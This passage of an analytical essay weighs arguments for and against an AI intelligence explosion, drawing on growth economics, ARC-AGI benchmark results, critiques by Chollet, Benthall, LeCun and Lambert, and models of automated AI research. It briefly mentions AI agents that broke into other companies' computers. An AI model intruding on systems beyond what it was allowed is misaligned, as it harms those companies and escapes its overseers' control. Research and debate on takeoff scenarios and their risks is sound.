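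If machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then goes to infinity before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. So a model that includes both of the economists' objections can still produce an explosion, though the weak links delay it until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

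Jones and Tonetti's historical inputs are shaky. They asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic". For private business, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The results have also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a forecast from an earlier draft that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

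Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because its author expects machines to take over tasks sooner than Jones will consider. Nobody in this exchange denies that a task machines can't do can hold up the rest, but they disagree about how long any task will stay beyond machines. Past automation is a poor guide to that if AI can learn new tasks without a new machine for each one.

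### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use the economists' own tools to reach a far more dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, several research sectors help one another. Better software might help engineers design better chips, which can then run more software research. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation that they fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

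A rough calculation of our own shows why 5 per cent might matter. Suppose software research has returns of 0.8, which alone would fall short of the threshold. Suppose also that chip research has returns of 5, as in the historical figures, and that AI does 5 per cent of it. If doubling AI's research capacity raises total effort on chips by about 5 per cent of a doubling, the chip loop contributes 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. Adding this to the 0.8 from software gives 1.05, just above the threshold.

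This calculation ignores the time it takes to build chip factories. It also assumes that the 95 per cent of chip research that people still do wouldn't slow the automated 5 per cent, whereas the weak-links argument is that it would. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

The six-year figure therefore assumes a lot:

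- AI already does all software research. The simulation doesn't predict when that will happen.
- AI does some of the research in other sectors too.
- Returns to research stay close to what recent AI progress suggests.
- Any remaining human tasks disappear quickly enough not to stall the loops.

Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario can accept all of Davidson and colleagues' mathematics and still reject the first and last assumptions.

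### Thorstad against the growth assumptions

Thorstad is a philosopher, but his case rests largely on economics. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" makes sense and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that they would then become orders of magnitude more intelligent at an accelerating rate. Harder ideas and bottlenecks are two of his five reasons.

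Thorstad also argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model extended the past growth of world population and got an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Extraordinary evidence is a fair demand for anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence. The demand has less force against a more modest explosion, such as a decade of AI progress in a year. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge.

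His fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Limits like these mean that growth must end eventually, but it could end before or after machines are far better than people at research.

The last of the five is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration and found that computing power grew exponentially in each field while performance rose only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

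The straight lines partly reflect the choice of scale. Ord points out that in chess, steady progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. An AI company can also use extra hardware without making its systems more intelligent. Twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same artificial researcher, and Bloom and colleagues' accounting is based on the number of researchers. The copies might duplicate one another's work or wait to run experiments, so twice as many may not get twice as much done. But the loop depends on how much research gets done, which a machine's intelligence score only partly determines.

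Thorstad then turns to the positive arguments, and objects that Chalmers's example of Turing dates from the easy early days of computing and confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If Chalmers means design ability throughout, the example still fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. This objection seems right, so Turing's example is very little evidence for the proportionality thesis.

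Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because better brain emulations, more data and more hardware would help. Thorstad accepts that they would, but sees no sign that they would help enough for long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be all that is missing, which Thorstad thinks restates the hope that recalcitrance will be low. Thorstad's most specific objection is to the assumption that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. Bostrom supported it by supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad says effort on chips rose 18-fold, so recalcitrance was increasing.

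Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more *unit* of intelligence, while the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for a *doubling*. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. If we measure $I$ by chip density, as Bostrom's illustration more or less does, the effort per unit fell enormously, roughly as $1/I^{0.8}$. Bostrom's equation for a system working alone then becomes $dI/dt = gI^{1.8}$ instead of $gI^2$, and $I$ still reaches infinity in finite time. So the history of chip research changes Bostrom's exponent but not his conclusion. Thorstad's stronger point is that chip density is a bad measure of intelligence, and Bostrom offers no better one.

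### Could one project outgrow the rest?

Robin Hanson objected to the idea of a single winner in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, which people in different places make and then sell, copy or leak. A project that cut itself off from others would, on his view, lose access to nearly all of these innovations.

Suppose an industry makes a hundred useful improvements a year. One company makes five of them and can copy or buy the other 95. If it relies only on its own improvements, it has to become twenty times as productive to match its old rate of progress. To pull away from its rivals, it has to become even more productive and stop them from copying what it finds.

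Hanson illustrated the point with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to build better tools until it takes over whole industries. Investors would laugh at the plan, although it is not impossible. The nearest real case he found was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and wanted his team to use its inventions to become better inventors. The inventions spread around the world, but the laboratory did not take over any industry.

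Yudkowsky replied that an AI could rewrite its own thinking, which no firm can do. A single project might find the key insights first if a few deep ones account for most of intelligence, but Hanson's picture fits better if intelligence comes from a large store of knowledge and many modest tricks. Either way, Hanson's argument is about who gains from an explosion. He thought the world economy might one day double in months or less, and expected many firms to share in that growth.

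An AI system might be dangerous without adding much to economic growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link is enough to break a chain, while strengthening it requires improving nearly every link. An AI system that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else would add little to national income, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

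### Looking for the singularity in the data

The economist William Nordhaus tested whether an economic singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, was already approaching. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the main assumptions of Nordhaus's model: the number of workers is constant, capital gets 10 per cent better every year, and computers and software can replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth speeds up as capital takes over more of the economy, even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore has no machines that design better machines. Nordhaus's six tests check whether capital is replacing workers, so they would not directly detect Good's feedback loop.

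In 2021 Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". Two of the six tests came out positive, but when he extended those trends, the singularity was roughly a century or more away. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of his signs along with some others, and its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives the results as of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's evidence, July 2026 |
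|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out, the ratio might fall instead |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Positive | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
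| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Negative | Left out for now, hard to measure |

Of Stanford's twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence. It compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so one that has climbed steadily for decades can be rated strong without any recent change. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private capital, are continuing upward trends that began before today's AI systems.

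Many economists nevertheless take rapid change seriously. On 13 July 2026 the same lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined a call to prepare for AI's economic effects. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the statement, which warns of a possible transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

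Jones and Tonetti's fast case has economic growth above 6 per cent a year by 2030, so national accounts could rule it out within a few years. But those accounts could not rule out a rapid rise in what AI systems can do inside the companies that build them, before most of the economy uses it.

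## Machine-learning researchers' objections

Several people who build or study learning systems also doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, though they reject different parts of the argument. Chollet and the information scientist Sebastian Benthall argue that a machine can't become vastly more intelligent just by working on itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong technology for reaching human-level intelligence. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but expects friction to prevent runaway improvement.

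### A better brain in the same world

Chollet made his case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. It rests on three premises:

1. Intelligence fits a particular situation. A human brain is good at human problems in a human body, and might not survive a week in the body of an octopus.
2. Most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. A clever child who grows up in the wild doesn't invent science.
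3. Self-improving systems already exist, and they advance roughly linearly. Science produces better instruments, which help scientists do better science. Yet Chollet judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

He concluded that the surrounding civilisation would limit even a machine with a superhuman brain. No person can build a greater intelligence alone, and he thought no machine could either. In the AI Podcast interview *What is Intelligence?*, he said science is probably the closest thing we have to a recursively self-improving superhuman AI.

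Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI. He accepts that a learner needs some experience of its situation, but not that it needs a lot, since people can work on the Moon although none of their ancestors lived there. He also argues that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, so several of Chollet's arguments would equally prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

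Chollet noted that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from their differences about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. This reply defeats Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show how much such a brain would achieve.

Go is a better example for Yudkowsky. Generations of players built up knowledge of how to play it well, and no individual could have reinvented it all. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed those players after three days of playing against itself. So one system can sometimes outdo everything a culture has accumulated. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games and see who won each one. AI research is only partly like that. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether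 a new design gives a better model may take a large training run.

Yudkowsky argues against the third premise by citing the world economy, which reinvests its output and has grown exponentially. This example disproves Chollet's claim that no self-improving system can grow exponentially, but growth of a few per cent a year is too slow to be called an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear. He blames this on the way people organise science, and adds that every new scientist has to learn from scratch what a machine could copy. The history of science is weak evidence either way, because scientists' brains stayed the same throughout.

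Chollet also wrote that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still use ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments. At that rate, they would still make fifty years of progress in a year.

The second premise has become much weaker as an argument about machines since 2017. Language models learn from the written record, so their training data now includes a large part of the culture that Chollet described as lying outside the brain.

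### Chollet's own tests

In 2019 Chollet also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that a system can't solve by recalling similar ones, to test for what he thought AI lacked. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, people score above 95 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored only about 10 per cent, even after years of building larger models. Chollet took this as evidence that larger models were memorising skills. Scores rose after 2024, when developers turned to what The Decoder calls test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to a new problem while working on it.

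The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder one, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 small interactive environments, similar to video games, with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People solved all of them, but every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

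The rapid improvement came within six months.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First ARC test | GPT-4.5 | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026, harness with OpenAI's memory features | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

These scores depend on efficiency as well as on games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good first-time human player takes by the number the AI takes, and squares the result. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human to finish a level scores 1 per cent for it. Part of the jump from 0.37 to 62.7 may therefore come from solving levels more efficiently.

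A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7 per cent as the figure the benchmark supports, and it is the fairer number for comparing companies' models. But the higher score doesn't come from hand-coded answers, because GPT-6 Astra's memory features contain no strategy for any particular game. By contrast, a hand-built harness in March took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on a game its builders knew and to 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

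ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also corrects the foundation's own prediction that machines would still need more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

The gap between the two harnesses partly supports Chollet's second premise, because the same model did much better in better surroundings. But dependence on tools slows a machine down only if the tools are slow to make, and engineers can change a harness without waiting for civilisation to advance. Astra wrote its own route-finders and planners for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code.

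ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The games also do not test whether a system can design a better AI. Astra's results on them remove one reason for thinking that machines can't cope with unfamiliar problems, but they do not show that an intelligence explosion will happen. The foundation is considering how to test recursive self-improvement.

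### How much can a learner get from its data?

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017) bases a different objection on the mathematics of prediction. It sets out Bostrom's argument as eight propositions. Besides the claims about effort and recalcitrance, these include the claims that any intelligent system will want to become more intelligent because that helps with its other goals, that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values, and that exponential growth in intelligence is enough for an explosion. Benthall adds a ninth proposition, that to become more intelligent in a domain, a system has to get better at predicting what happens there. If predictions become very hard to improve, he argues, no system can set off an explosion by itself.

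He represents prediction with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

The system starts with a *prior*, a probability $P(H)$ for each hypothesis $H$. It then sees data $D$, and the rule gives the new probability. Benthall finds four ways to predict better, each with an obstacle:

| Improvement | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| More accurate calculation | Nothing beats a perfect calculation |
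| Faster calculation | The hardware sets a maximum speed |
| A better prior | Without data, the system has no grounds for changing it |
| Better data | The system has to get it from the world |

Cleverness can't replace data. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, even a perfect statistician's estimate of its true rate of heads has a typical error of about five percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 tosses, and each further halving takes four times as many. Benthall says that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence for reasons like this, growth is only linear, as in the pessimistic case in the earlier table for Bostrom's equation.

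The argument is weakest where it infers limited growth from limited data. What a perfect learner could extract from the data limits only systems that are already close to perfect, and today's systems seem to be far from it. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* gives LeCun's estimate that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. A person reading twelve hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much. People learn to write and reason from far less text, though they also learn from their senses.

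Benthall's treatment of the prior is also too strict. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for sixteen tosses, starting with heads. A program that only counts heads gives even odds for the next toss, while a person sees the pattern and bets on heads. Yudkowsky uses this example against Chollet, but it applies here too. Both predictors have the same data, and in Benthall's scheme the person has a better prior. AI researchers routinely look for better priors by trying different learning methods on problems they already have and keeping the ones that predict best. An automated researcher could use old data in the same way to get better at learning from new data.

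Benthall's limits apply most strictly to a system that gets no new data or hardware, but an AI system could collect new data by running experiments. Benthall himself says his argument isn't decisive. For an AI company, the argument then depends on how quickly its systems can get the data they need. Xataka cites an Epoch AI estimate that models could exhaust the good public text on the internet between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, though, models can generate and check their own attempts at problems.

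Uncertainty about the future would also limit a superintelligence. In weather forecasting, small errors in today's measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every two days, a forecaster who wants to see twenty days further ahead needs measurements about a thousand times as precise. A superintelligence would have the same problem, so we shouldn't expect it to plan decades ahead with complete confidence.

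How much unpredictability limits a machine depends on the task. A machine might be far better than us at predicting how a program will run but hardly better at predicting an election. AI research rarely needs long forecasts, because researchers can change something, measure the result and adjust. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a machine could plan world domination flawlessly than to the claim that its research ability could rise quickly.

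### Are language models a dead end?

In September 2026, LeCun told students in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He argues that human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, and that text conveys too little of it.

He supports this with a calculation given in a Chinese news report of 30 November 2026, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). A large model's training text is 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes from sight alone.

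The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains, because one moment of vision is usually almost the same as the last. Blind children receive almost none of those terabytes and still develop human intelligence, so a shortage of visual data can't fully explain what models lack.

LeCun has better evidence from machines that have to act in the world. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. But he also says that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics. Much of AI research consists of code and mathematics, so a model might speed up the design of its successors even if it were useless at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

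It would still need new ideas, and LeCun doubts that language models have any. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he said in May 2026 that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing that, and Astra's scores four months later make it harder to argue that language models can't do it. In the same report, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, made the narrower criticism that models still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Success at short games doesn't settle whether they can.

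LeCun may be right about language models, but he doesn't argue that human-level AI is impossible. His company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world will change and what an action will do. Good's argument would apply to these models if they reached human level. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun also said that better design would have prevented recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. That claim is about controlling AI systems and has no bearing on how fast they can improve.

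### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts more of the case for an explosion. In March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he wrote that AI was already automating engineering and would go on to automate basic model research. He thinks that a runaway loop needs three further things:

1. The loop is closed, so that models can keep producing better models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so that each model brings bigger improvements than the last.
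3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert expects friction to undermine all three. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. A leading model has to be good at many things at once, and most of the difficulty in late training is in gaining the last few per cent without damaging other abilities. Lambert remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

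He also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, and somebody has to give them work. One researcher can direct three or four agents, but few can find useful tasks for 300 every day. Even with perfect direction, if a tenth of a project can't be split up, the speedup is subject to the tenfold limit from Ana's report. Ten agents finish the project about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. Lambert also expects some friction from office politics, since people will still decide which projects get expensive computers, but he considers this minor.

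His third condition is stricter than it needs to be. Fermi's pile lost more than half of its neutrons, but the reaction still grew because enough were left to keep $k$ above 1. A loop with losses can also run away if its gains are large enough to cover them. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

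Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In the earlier growth equation, $\dot{A} = kA^p$, progress is exactly linear only if $p$ is 0, meaning that better AI doesn't speed up the next improvement. A technology that starts at 1 and improves at an initial rate of 20 per cent a year reaches 3 after ten years if $p$ is 0, 4 if $p$ is 0.5 and 7.4 if $p$ is 1. Friction could therefore prevent an explosion even if progress still speeds up. Lambert doesn't say how strong he expects the friction to be, or on what scale he would measure progress.

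Some evidence has appeared since he wrote. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, quotes a November study by METR, which found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence from the published version.

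Progress that doubles its rate is not linear, at least over that period. But Lambert had expected a huge step in 2026, and he thinks AI will automate well-specified tasks most easily. Hyperdimensional also reports the criticism that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than its models' capabilities. If that is right, the loop could be losing efficiency, as Lambert predicted, even while progress speeds up.

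## The case restated as a growth model

Since 2023, several researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously have tried to quantify Bostrom's recalcitrance and Lambert's friction, using growth models that economists built to study ordinary research. In these models, each software improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also makes the automated researchers looking for it more numerous or more capable. Progress speeds up if the researchers' combined ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

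### From Davidson to Chan

In 2023 Tom Davidson wrote a draft report on AI takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy. His post about it, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously as developers use more training compute. The model forecasts fast change without requiring a sudden jump in capabilities. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. Readers can change his inputs in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

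In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson later asked the narrower question of what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues built on that work in September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

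Those names show that the argument now has support from leading scientists and people inside the companies. They add less to the evidence, because Eth and Davidson are also co-authors and the paper's main numbers come from one earlier set of estimates.

### Papers per doubling

Forethought explains the comparison with a toy model. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling needs more papers because the easy ideas are gone, and the pace of progress depends on how many more.

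| | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples each time | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress fizzles in the first, while in the second the doublings get shorter and infinitely many of them fit within eight months. If the number of papers needed for each doubling exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

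The returns to research effort, $r$, summarise this as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, $r$ is about 0.63 in the case that fizzles and about 1.7 in the case that explodes.

### The equation

Chan and colleagues write the speed of software progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software quality and $E$ is effective research labour, which counts better or faster researchers as more than one. The exponent $\lambda$ describes what a larger workforce achieves at any one moment. It is an elasticity, and it is below 1 if people duplicate one another's work. To see what $\beta$ does, divide both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

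$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain gets harder more quickly as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

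$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the earlier growth equation, $\dot{A} = kA^p$, with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth is faster than exponential if $p$ is above 1, which requires $\lambda$ to be larger than $\beta$, or equivalently $r = \lambda/\beta$ to be above 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' sum over feedback loops, existing software contributes $1-\beta$ and the automated workforce contributes $\lambda$.

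The step $E = kA$ holds only under full automation. If a fixed number of people do the research, $E$ is constant and $p$ is only $1-\beta$. Estimates for AI put $\beta$ close to 1, so progress would be almost linear. Chollet's claim that science advances linearly is therefore compatible with an explosion once machines replace the scientists. But if some essential task still needs a person, doubling the number of machines no longer doubles the effective workforce, and the derivation fails.

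The model also gives definite forms to Bostrom's two quantities in $dI/dt = O/R$.

| Growth model | Bostrom's equation | Behaviour after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, software quality | $I$, intelligence | Rises |
| $E^{\lambda}$, what the workforce achieves | $O$, optimization power | Rises as $A^{\lambda}$ |
| $A^{\beta-1}$, difficulty of one more unit | $R$, recalcitrance | Rises if $\beta$ is above 1, falls if it is below |

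The match in the first row is loose because $A$ usually measures how much compute better algorithms save, which is only an indirect measure of intelligence. The last row shows a change in the argument. In the case where Bostrom's equation reached infinity, recalcitrance fell as $1/I$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$. With $\beta$ near 1, recalcitrance hardly changes. The argument's defenders no longer need improvement to get easier, but they do need research output to rise more than proportionally with software quality.

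### Estimating r before full automation

Researchers can estimate $r$ now, because human research also turns effort into better software. If software quality doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, $r$ would be about 1.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, and progress by existing estimates of how fast efficiency had grown. The central estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent intervals.

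| Field | 90% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 |

Only the interval for language models, the field that matters most, lies entirely above 1. But all these intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because they assume that the equation and the data are right. Each field has only one data point on progress, an average growth rate over several years, which is too little to check whether the equation fits.

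Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training about threefold. They give compute roughly two-thirds of the weight in research and staff the rest. On our arithmetic, $r$ is then about 0.96, just below the threshold, even when compute keeps growing alongside the workforce.

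The best data come from computer chess. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish estimate the gain from each new improvement and record how many tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimate was above 1 in four other areas of software, but there was too little data to rule out a value below 1. The estimate for the whole American economy is only about 0.25. So software research seems to have unusually high returns, but $r$ is close enough to 1 that modest errors could change whether the estimate falls above or below it.

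Forethought adjusts the estimate of $r$ up and then down. Most studies measure only the efficiency of the training algorithm, so they miss both new abilities and later improvements, such as fine-tuning and the software around a model. Eth and Davidson think each omission could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5–2 because past progress relied on growing hardware, and their scenario holds hardware fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes the threshold.

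### A tenfold pace in 17 months

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, or $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

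They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes $\log_2(10)/0.39$, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, progress that would take a year today takes about five weeks.

We can repeat the calculation with lower values of $\lambda$ and everything else unchanged. All times are in months.

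| $\lambda$ | $r$ | First doubling | Second | Ninth | All nine | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 17 | 11 times today's |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 | Same as today's |
| 0.71 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 107 | Under a sixth of today's |

In the bottom row, machines do all the research and never stop improving, but progress keeps slowing down. The intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow doesn't happen in this case, even though the rest of his story comes true.

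In the top row, progress would speed up only modestly at first. Software quality would double about 3.7 times in the first year, compared with 2.7 times at today's steady pace. It would then double five more times in the next five months. Under a literal reading of the equation, software quality would reach infinity about 19 months after full automation, although Chan and colleagues say that physical limits must push $r$ below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit just above human level, partly because training the first fully automated researchers will probably have taken far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up.

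A fizzle can also be fast for a while if it starts from a higher speed. In Eth and Davidson's example, $r$ is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making a 32-fold improvement in about ten months. So someone who expects $r$ to be below 1 could still expect an alarming first year.

The follow-up paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

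### How many automated researchers?

Chan and colleagues separately estimate how large the automated workforce would be at the start. They calculate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a day's work taking ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ today.

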